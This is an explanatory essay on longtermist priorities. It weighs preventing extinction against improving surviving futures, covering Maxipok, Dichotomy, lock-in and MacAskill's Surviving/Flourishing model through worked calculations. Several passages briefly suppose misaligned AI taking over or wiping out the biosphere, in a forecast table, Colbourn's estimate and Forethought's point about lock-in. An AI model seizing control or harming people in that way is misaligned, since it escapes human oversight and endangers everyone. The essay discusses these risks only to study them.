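Soares's scale separates futures that most definitions of existential catastrophe group together, such as a universe of misery (a dystopia) and a lifeless one ("meh"). But the good levels involve the whole reachable universe, so on a linear view, a permanent common-sense utopia around one star falls below "pretty good" and counts as "meh". That label poorly fits a world where a hundred billion people live wonderfully. The scale has more levels than the usual definitions but still mostly measures missed potential.

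### One forecast, several probabilities

A probability of existential catastrophe is hard to interpret without a definition. Consider a forecaster who expects one of six outcomes to become permanent this century, with the scores given on a linear view:

| Outcome | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 4% | 0 |
| Totalitarianism on Earth | 3% | about 0 |
| AI takeover that leaves people one galaxy | 8% | about 0 |
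| Common-sense utopia around one star | 15% | about 0 |
| A future with 5% of the best feasible value | 60% | 0.05 |
| Half of all resources used ideally | 10% | 0.5 |

The expected value is 0.6 × 5% + 0.1 × 50%, or 8%. The forecaster can now give at least three answers:

- The probability of extinction is 4%.
- The probability of a near-zero future is 30%. The probability of losing at least half of the expected value is also 30%.
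- The probability of losing at least 90% of the best feasible future is 90%.

These numbers all come from one forecast, though they could be mistaken for those of an optimist, a worried person and a complete pessimist. The answer can also change if the forecaster changes her moral view but not her predictions. If she adopted a bounded view on which common-sense utopia was close to the upper limit of value, and the AI did no harm with its galaxies, her probability of a near-zero future would drop from 30% to 7%.

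Estimates of existential risk can also depend on when a catastrophe is counted as happening. Convergence Analysis quotes Ord's explanation that his estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years includes disasters that pass the point of no return in that time, even if their worst effects come later. Counting only disasters whose worst effects had already happened by then would give a lower estimate, most obviously for slow ones like climate change.

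Unclear wording has also caused confusion in published estimates. Convergence Analysis cites a study in which Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that a global pandemic from a certain kind of research had a one in ten thousand chance of causing an "existential risk". Other researchers pointed out that this could mean either a one in ten thousand chance of extinction or the same chance of a pandemic that might cause extinction. The second reading is implausible because any global pandemic carries at least a small risk of extinction, but readers have to work that out themselves.

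The term "existential catastrophe" would cause less trouble if nearly every likely future were either very good or close to worthless. Forethought quotes Bostrom's remark that the concept is less useful when plausible futures vary continuously, and in that case it's better to use separate terms. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise saying "extinction risk" when we mean extinction, because everyone understands it. We could call a miserable permanent regime a dystopia, and describe permanent common-sense utopia as a flourishing future that falls far short of its potential. A forecaster could then report, for example, a 4% chance of extinction, a 3% chance of permanent totalitarianism and a 23% chance that people will flourish but achieve only a tiny share of what was possible.

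## Preventing extinction or improving the future

Whether someone calls common-sense utopia a success or a failure should not by itself determine whether they work on preventing extinction or on reaching something better. Two people who disagree about the label should have the same priorities if they agree about how much better each future is than the others, how likely each one is and what their efforts can change.

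### What one percentage point is worth

The expected value of the future is roughly Surviving multiplied by Flourishing. MacAskill illustrates this with a Surviving of 0.8 and a Flourishing of 0.1, which he says are close to his own views. The expected value is then 0.08, and adding one percentage point to either number gives:

- Surviving: 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081, a gain of 0.001
- Flourishing: 0.8 × 0.11 = 0.088, a gain of 0.008

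An extra point of Flourishing is worth eight times as much as an extra point of Surviving. The Flourishing point improves the future in the 80% of cases where humanity survives, while the Surviving point adds a 1% chance of a future worth only 0.1 on average.

The result doesn't depend on measuring value as a fraction. If the best feasible future is worth 10 billion units, the gains are 10 million and 80 million units, and the second is still eight times the first. The average surviving future is then worth a billion units, and calling it magnificent or disappointing doesn't change either gain.

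A different view about value or a different forecast changes the ratio. The table shows how much we would gain by making survival certain, and how much by making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one.

| Outlook | Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's illustration | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| His most extreme example | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
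| Flourishing futures near a low ceiling | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Survival unlikely | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

In MacAskill's illustration, perfecting the future is worth 36 times as much as guaranteeing survival. If flourishing futures score 0.8, the two are worth the same. Someone could move between these outlooks by adopting a bounded view, without changing a single prediction about what will happen. (The 0.72 and the 0.16 would then come from different moral views, so we couldn't compare them without a common scale.)

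Pessimism about survival can also make the two kinds of work equal in scale. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), several researchers debated whether to work on preventing extinction or on improving the futures in which we survive. One of them, Greg Colbourn, put the chance that misaligned superintelligent AI wipes out the biosphere this century at about 90%, unless the world enforces a moratorium on building it. Someone who agrees, and who also puts Flourishing at 0.1, has no reason to prefer either kind of work on grounds of scale.

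Since nobody can perfect the future, MacAskill also considers a smaller improvement. On his figures, raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as removing the risk of not surviving. He adds Trammell's point that a world that only just avoids extinction is probably badly coordinated or vulnerable in other ways, so its future may be worse than average. If such worlds are worth 0.05 instead of 0.1, an extra percentage point of Surviving adds only 0.0005, and an extra point of Flourishing is worth 16 times as much.

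Still, these comparisons are between percentage points, and a point of Surviving may be much harder or easier to gain than a point of Flourishing. With MacAskill's figures, working on Surviving does more good if the same effort would raise it by more than eight times as many points as it would raise Flourishing. He calls doubts about whether anyone can improve Flourishing the strongest argument against his position, and because of them he claims only that the two kinds of work are "in the same ballpark". He also accepts that we may have special obligations to people alive today, and that these generally favour Surviving.

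Surviving covers other disasters as well as extinction, which matters in disputes about the size of the risk. In Tremlett's symposium, Moorhouse put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth dies out this century at much less than 1%, partly because he counted surviving AI systems as intelligent life. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return at between 1% and 5%. If the risk of extinction is 1% and Flourishing is 0.1, preventing all extinction adds about 0.001. Most of the 20% shortfall in Surviving in MacAskill's illustration would then have to come from other disasters, such as an AI takeover that leaves a worthless future.

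### Astronomical waste

The case for putting survival first goes back to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which compared reducing existential risk with speeding up progress. To illustrate his argument with round numbers, suppose humanity could settle 10²² star systems, each with 100 billion people who live for a century, and sustain those populations for a billion years. There would be 10³³ people alive at any time, so delaying settlement by a century would mean 10³³ fewer lives.

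But a billion years contains ten million centuries, so the delay loses only a ten-millionth of the total. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point gains 1% of the total, or 10³⁸ lives. That would make up for a delay of ten million years, about the same figure Bostrom reached. As Forethought quotes him, minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who add up everyone's wellbeing and are neutral about risk.

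A century's delay would lose a tiny fraction of the future's value, but that fraction amounts to a colossal number of lives. We can't tell from either measure what to do about the delay. Hurrying is a poor priority because reducing risk gains a hundred thousand times as much, whether we count lives or fractions. If we could do nothing about risk, hurrying would be enormously worthwhile on a linear view.

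The argument also leaves out the option of improving the futures in which we survive. Permanently making every such future 1% better would gain nearly as much as raising the chance of survival by one percentage point, and far more than avoiding a century's delay. So Bostrom's comparison shows that safety matters more than speed, but not that it matters more than the quality of the future.

Bostrom later proposed Maxipok as a rule of thumb for anyone acting out of impersonal concern: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule treats all OK outcomes alike. That is harmless if they are nearly equal in value, or if we can't do anything to get a better one.

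### A safer future that is worth less

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, Forethought argues that Maxipok can lead people to make the future worse. The paper compares each action with a baseline in which someone simply wastes the time or money they could have used. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if we avoid it, with *b* for the baseline and *x* for the action. Counting a catastrophe as zero, the action adds

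(*Pₓ* − *P_b*) × *K_b* + *Pₓ* × (*Kₓ* − *K_b*)

The part before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The part after it is the action's trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if there is no catastrophe. Followers of Maxipok consider only existential impact.

Forethought then imagines a time when small terrorist groups can make bioweapons that would kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If the future without the government is worth 1, provided humanity survives, then:

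- Existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01
- Trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05
- Total: −0.04

Maxipok implies that the world should form the government, even though doing so loses five times as much value as it gains. The example isn't an argument against world government in general, because if the risk from terrorists were 6%, the total would be +0.01 and the government would be worth having.

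Maxipok gives the wrong answer here even on an absolute measure of success. On a linear view, 5% of the value of a future spanning 10²² star systems is as much as 5 × 10²⁰ of them would hold, and losing it outweighs the expected gain in safety. People might reasonably call both outcomes very good, since a wonderful future is still wonderful with 5% less value, but treating both as simply "OK" ignores that loss.

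There are two other reasons to hesitate over the verdict. A 1% risk of killing some eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, while most of the 5% loss would fall on people who don't exist yet. Someone who gives extra weight to people alive now could therefore support the government without making an arithmetic mistake. The verdict also depends on the loss being permanent. If the government lasted a thousand years out of a billion and had no effects afterwards, it would reduce the future's value by only a twenty-millionth, and Maxipok would give the right answer.

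### Are futures all or nothing?

Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. Forethought's stronger version of this claim, called Dichotomy, is that possible futures cluster near zero value or near some very high value, with little probability in between, and that nothing we do can move the future outside those clusters.

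Suppose that every future scores either about 0 or between 0.99 and 1. Improving a good future could then add at most 0.01, while turning a bad future into a good one would add at least about 0.99. The supposition rules out, for example, a world government that permanently reduced the value of a good future by 5%, because that future would score about 0.95. Nearly all the value of the best actions would come from preventing catastrophe. Forethought defines a precise version of Maxipok in these terms, as the claim that any action that is near the best overall is also near the best on existential impact.

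One reason to believe Dichotomy is that decent civilisations might keep improving until they are nearly perfect. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best track over time, so a society good enough to reach 1% of the possible value would go on to reach 90%. Forethought offers the counterexample of an immortal dictator who controls everything. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might deliberately avoid learning it.

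A more hopeful argument relies on wealth. People get less and less out of spending more on themselves, but someone who wants to do good can always do more of it. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

U = 100 ln(*x*) + *y*

where *x* is what they spend on themselves and *y* is what they spend on moral aims. After the first 100 units, each further unit does more for them if they spend it on moral aims. With a million units, they would spend 99.99% of their wealth that way, even though they began by spending only on themselves.

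Forethought accepts that something like this could happen but points out that moral aims can be mistaken. Very rich people might fill the galaxies with temples to their god. Some selfish desires never run out, such as wanting to live as long as possible. And if many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth can satisfy them all.

Low ceilings on value could also produce Dichotomy, though Forethought rejects them for the same reasons that made them a doubtful answer to the gamble on the best future. Dichotomy could also arise if the best use of resources is vastly better than any other. Forethought calls this hypothetical best good "valorium". If valorium is more than a thousand times as valuable as anything else, a civilisation's future is superb if it makes valorium and worth almost nothing if it makes something else instead.

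Support for this claim has to come from how people are likely to use their resources. The fact that nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless isn't enough, because people deliberately make rare arrangements, such as cars. The evidence about how people will use their resources is thin, some of it points the other way, and Forethought remains agnostic. Perceived brightness, loudness and weight roughly follow the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there is some sign that pleasure does too, which would make extreme experiences less extreme than they might otherwise be.

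Even if valorium exists, several groups might divide up space. If those who want to make valorium get 30% of the galaxies, the future scores about 0.3, and helping them get 31% would improve it without preventing any catastrophe. With many groups, the score might become quite predictable. If 10,000 groups with equal shares each had an independent 10% chance of making valorium, the future's score would almost certainly be between 0.09 and 0.11. Possible futures would then cluster tightly around a score far below the best, and raising each group's chance to 11% would raise the whole cluster.

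Forethought's other general argument is that we don't know which of these pictures is right. If someone gives Dichotomy a 50% chance, and otherwise thinks every score from 0 to 1 equally likely, then she gives a 25% chance to a score between 0.25 and 0.75, which is too high for her to treat the future as all or nothing. She could reply that more is at stake if valorium exists, so she should act as though it does. But by the same reasoning, she should give still more weight to a view on which the best use is a hundred thousand times better than most others, and more again to one on which it is ten billion times better, with no obvious place to stop.

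### Surviving into the wrong future

Dichotomy would support preventing existential catastrophes, but many of those leave people alive. Suppose that, if humanity survives, it has a 10% chance of a near-perfect future and a 90% chance of a nearly worthless one. Dichotomy then holds, but Flourishing is still only about 0.1. The best way to follow Maxipok might be to raise the chance of a near-perfect future if we survive, which MacAskill wants to do anyway.

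*Beyond Maxipok*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that reaching a great future takes so many correct decisions that nobody could get there by luck, and that if we get there, it will probably be because some decision-making process kept getting them right. The post therefore proposes that, besides avoiding catastrophe, we aim for what it calls good reflective governance. This means a society that thinks well enough, and starts from good enough values, to find its own way to a great future.

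But we don't yet know what such a society needs. A thoughtful dictatorship could also reflect carefully, yet miss something essential at the start and stay in power forever. So the post advises against committing to any particular design now. It recommends encouraging truth-seeking, cooperation and sincerity, which should help whatever the right design turns out to be. This advice is vague, but it is more informative than "avoid catastrophe" about how to get a great future once extinction is no longer a risk.

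### Whether improvements last

An improvement matters on these timescales only if it lasts. Extinction is permanent, whereas laws and values change all the time. In Tremlett's symposium, Mogensen worried that the effects of nudging institutions towards the best outcomes would fade unless some event locked them in.

Forethought points out that even if only extinction had lasting effects, that would justify maximising the chance that some civilisation descended from ours survives, rather than Maxipok. An AI takeover that killed every human could leave such a civilisation behind, so this narrower rule would give no reason to prevent it.

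Forethought doubts that the effects of present actions will all fade over time, for two reasons. Someone could give advanced AI systems the job of enforcing a constitution, and the systems could store copies of themselves and check that their goals hadn't changed. Star systems may also be easy to defend because attackers have to cross enormous distances, so whoever first claims one could keep it indefinitely. Smaller events could matter by affecting who is in charge when someone sets up such AI systems or claims star systems. A dictator who stays in power for ten years might use them to secure another twenty, and in that time develop the AI that makes the regime permanent.

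MacAskill told Mogensen that he thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much. Much of the case for working on Flourishing depends on these hunches about unprecedented events.

We also need to know which changes would be improvements. Suppose a reform will permanently make the future either 5% better or 5% worse, and we are 51% confident that it will help. The expected gain is

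0.51 × 5% − 0.49 × 5% = 0.1%

That just meets Forethought's threshold for a "grand challenge", but it is only a fiftieth of what the reform would gain if we were sure it would help. We can be much more confident that preventing extinction would help than that the reform would, at least if we expect the future to be good.

### Is Maxipok the kind of thing that can be false?

In forum comments collected as *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt objects to calling Maxipok false, because Bostrom offered it as, at best, a rule of thumb. A rule of thumb will sometimes give the wrong answer, so it should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might follow. The claim that nearly all impartial altruists should adopt Maxipok as a guiding principle, however, could be false.

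The world-government case shows that Maxipok has exceptions, but Cotton-Barratt says that he would want practical guidance for finding something better before giving up Maxipok. Forethought suggests, for example, writing expiry dates into major treaties so that countries have to renew them, and temporarily banning claims to resources in space. But as Cotton-Barratt observes, the paper doesn't argue directly that people who pursue these ideas will do more good than people who follow Maxipok.

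I think the exception is still useful to people who follow the rule. Before supporting a measure that makes extinction less likely, they could check whether it would permanently make the future worse.

Cotton-Barratt also thinks Forethought's version of Dichotomy is too strong to be a fair target. He has more sympathy for a weaker version, on which most lock-ins that predictably move us away from the best outcomes would leave us with less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. Those lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, so following Maxipok already means trying to prevent them.

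To see how far this would go, suppose that nine out of ten harmful lock-ins destroy 95% of the future's value, and that the tenth destroys 5%, as the world government does. The drastic ones account for

(0.9 × 95%) / (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 5%) ≈ 99.4%

of the expected loss, and ignoring the mild ones costs almost nothing. Cotton-Barratt allows for exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that does good things with its half and one that doesn't. If the tenth lock-in destroys half the value instead of 5%, the drastic ones still account for about 94% of the loss. On these numbers, Maxipok is a decent guide to *which* lock-ins to prevent. It would be a poor guide if mild lock-ins were much more common or much easier to prevent, and nobody has good evidence about either.

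### If nearly everything has to go right

Carl Shulman's worry that success might barely help if value is extremely fragile also matters for priorities. MacAskill replied that this depends on how many things have to go right, and the toy model of multiplied factors shows how strongly it depends on that number.

| | 5 factors | 100 factors |
|---|---|---|
| Average value if the factors are independent | 0.031 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
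| Average value after making one factor perfect | 0.063 | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| Average value if all factors rise and fall together | 0.17 | 0.0099 |

Perfecting one factor doubles the average value in both columns. This brings us noticeably closer to the best if there are five factors, but if there are a hundred, the average is still practically zero.

That alone doesn't favour working on survival. If Surviving is 0.8, making survival certain raises the expected value by a quarter in both columns, which is less than doubling it. Fragility matters for priorities when we aren't sure how fragile value is. Suppose there's an even chance that value depends on a hundred independent factors and that people will get most things right and score 0.8. Making survival certain adds

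0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08

while perfecting one factor in the fragile case adds less than 10⁻³⁰. Nearly everything we can gain is in the case where things tend to go right, so we should protect that case from extinction and from disasters like a permanent, capricious dictatorship.

MacAskill agrees, with his proviso about low ceilings, and adds that we could try to make the factors rise and fall together. Each factor would be no better on average, but a society that got one right would be likely to get the others right too. As the last row of the table shows, with a hundred factors this raises the average value from almost nothing to about 1%.

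This favours work on how a civilisation makes decisions over work on any one decision. For example, fixing a civilisation's treatment of animals would be worth little if it got ninety-nine other things wrong.

### What people can agree on

Hardly anyone wants humanity to die out, but people disagree about what a great future would be. Rival governments might agree to prevent extinction but be unable to agree on which values should shape the future. OscarD, a participant in Tremlett's symposium, suggested that this makes preventing extinction easier to work on, because there are more allies, but also makes efforts to change values more neglected.

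MacAskill accepted the framing and thought neglect was the bigger consideration. The US government values a statistical life at around $10 million. With roughly 330 million Americans, reducing the risk of a catastrophe that kills them all by 0.1 percentage points should be worth about

330 million × $10 million × 0.001 = $3.3 trillion

He didn't expect anyone to spend that much, but he took it as a sign of how much demand for safety there is. He expected governments to act on more of that demand as the dangers became clearer. He saw hardly any demand for making good use of other galaxies.

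Others in the discussion doubted the calculation. Tremlett himself pointed out that officials designed the $10 million figure for much smaller trade-offs, and that the government would spend far more to save a few hostages. The figure may still be evidence that people care more about extinction than about distant galaxies, but it is a poor guide to how much money will become available.

MacAskill's better argument comes from experience. A decade earlier, he doubted that anyone could do much about AI takeover, and there were very few places to work on it or donate. Research and new organisations changed that, and he thinks the same could happen with efforts to improve the future. This is a reason to explore the area, though people are more likely to remember neglected problems that turned out to be tractable than those that didn't.

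Neglect can also be a bad sign. Some areas get no attention because nobody has thought of them, but others are neglected because the people who care about them want opposite things. Tyler John, a symposium participant, suggested that attempts to change humanity's long-term course are power grabs by people with particular values, a view he called cynical and oversimplified. He still thought such attempts might be neglected, because few people compete for power over the distant future.

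Moorhouse describes one such disagreement in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. Some people think a great future must carry on recognisably human values, while others want successors radically different from us. The two groups could work together to prevent an AI catastrophe and then, he says, disagree profoundly about what should come next. Since success for one group could be failure for the other, we can't assume that their combined spending will improve the future. Work that helps them bargain or keep their options open partly avoids this problem.

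### Whether to steer by the best future

We can compare these priorities without knowing much about the best feasible future. Similarly, the economist Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that we can judge one society more just than another without describing a perfectly just one, just as we can find out whether Kilimanjaro is taller than Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is taller than both. To choose between a project that makes extinction less likely and one that improves institutions, we need to know how much each would add to the future's expected value. We don't need to know the value of the best feasible future, because it cancels out of the comparison.

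But always choosing the better of two nearby options can keep us from reaching the best one. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the philosopher Gerald Gaus pictures possible societies as a landscape in which height stands for justice. Walking uphill can take us to the top of a single smooth mountain, but in rugged country it may leave us on a low hill, across the valley from a much higher peak. We would then have a reason to go down only if we had some idea of where that peak was.

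Gaus warns that we know far more about societies like our own than about distant ones. Someone who insists on pursuing the ideal may therefore give up a nearby, fairly certain improvement for a goal they have misjudged. The best feasible future is about as distant from our own society as any could be, and MacAskill himself says we have almost no idea what it would look like.

The reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* who expects humanity to miss the near-best futures cited Gaus for similar points. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching such a future to sailing to a remote island, but the reader would rather improve the ship. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves think both approaches will probably miss the island. The reader therefore asked why we shouldn't aim for a very good future that we could reach and that would be resilient, and wondered whether the answer was just that a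 near-best future would be worth so much.

Sometimes that would have to be the answer. Suppose aiming for a reachable future gives a 90% chance of a score of 0.05, while aiming for the island gives a 5% chance of 0.5, with nothing otherwise:

0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025

The reachable future is the better aim, even though it falls well short of the best. But if it is a common-sense utopia that stays around one star, then on a linear view it is worth only about 10⁻²² as much as the best future, and almost any chance of reaching the best is worth more. Because the reader leans towards total utilitarianism, the choice depends heavily on how large the reachable future is.

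MacAskill's practical advice is closer to the reader's than the island metaphor suggests, because it is mostly about building a better ship. He wants us to aim for what he calls viatopia, a state from which society can guide itself to near-best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. A viatopia would plausibly have very little existential risk, room for many moral views, many futures still open, and careful ways of making major decisions.

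They may still differ over resilience. A society that is hard to disrupt may also be hard to change deliberately. If the reader's very good future can resist disasters but still reform itself, settling there for a while loses little, and its people can look for something better when they know more. If it is resilient because nobody can alter its institutions, then reaching it is a lock-in, and how much is lost depends on how much better the futures it rules out would have been.
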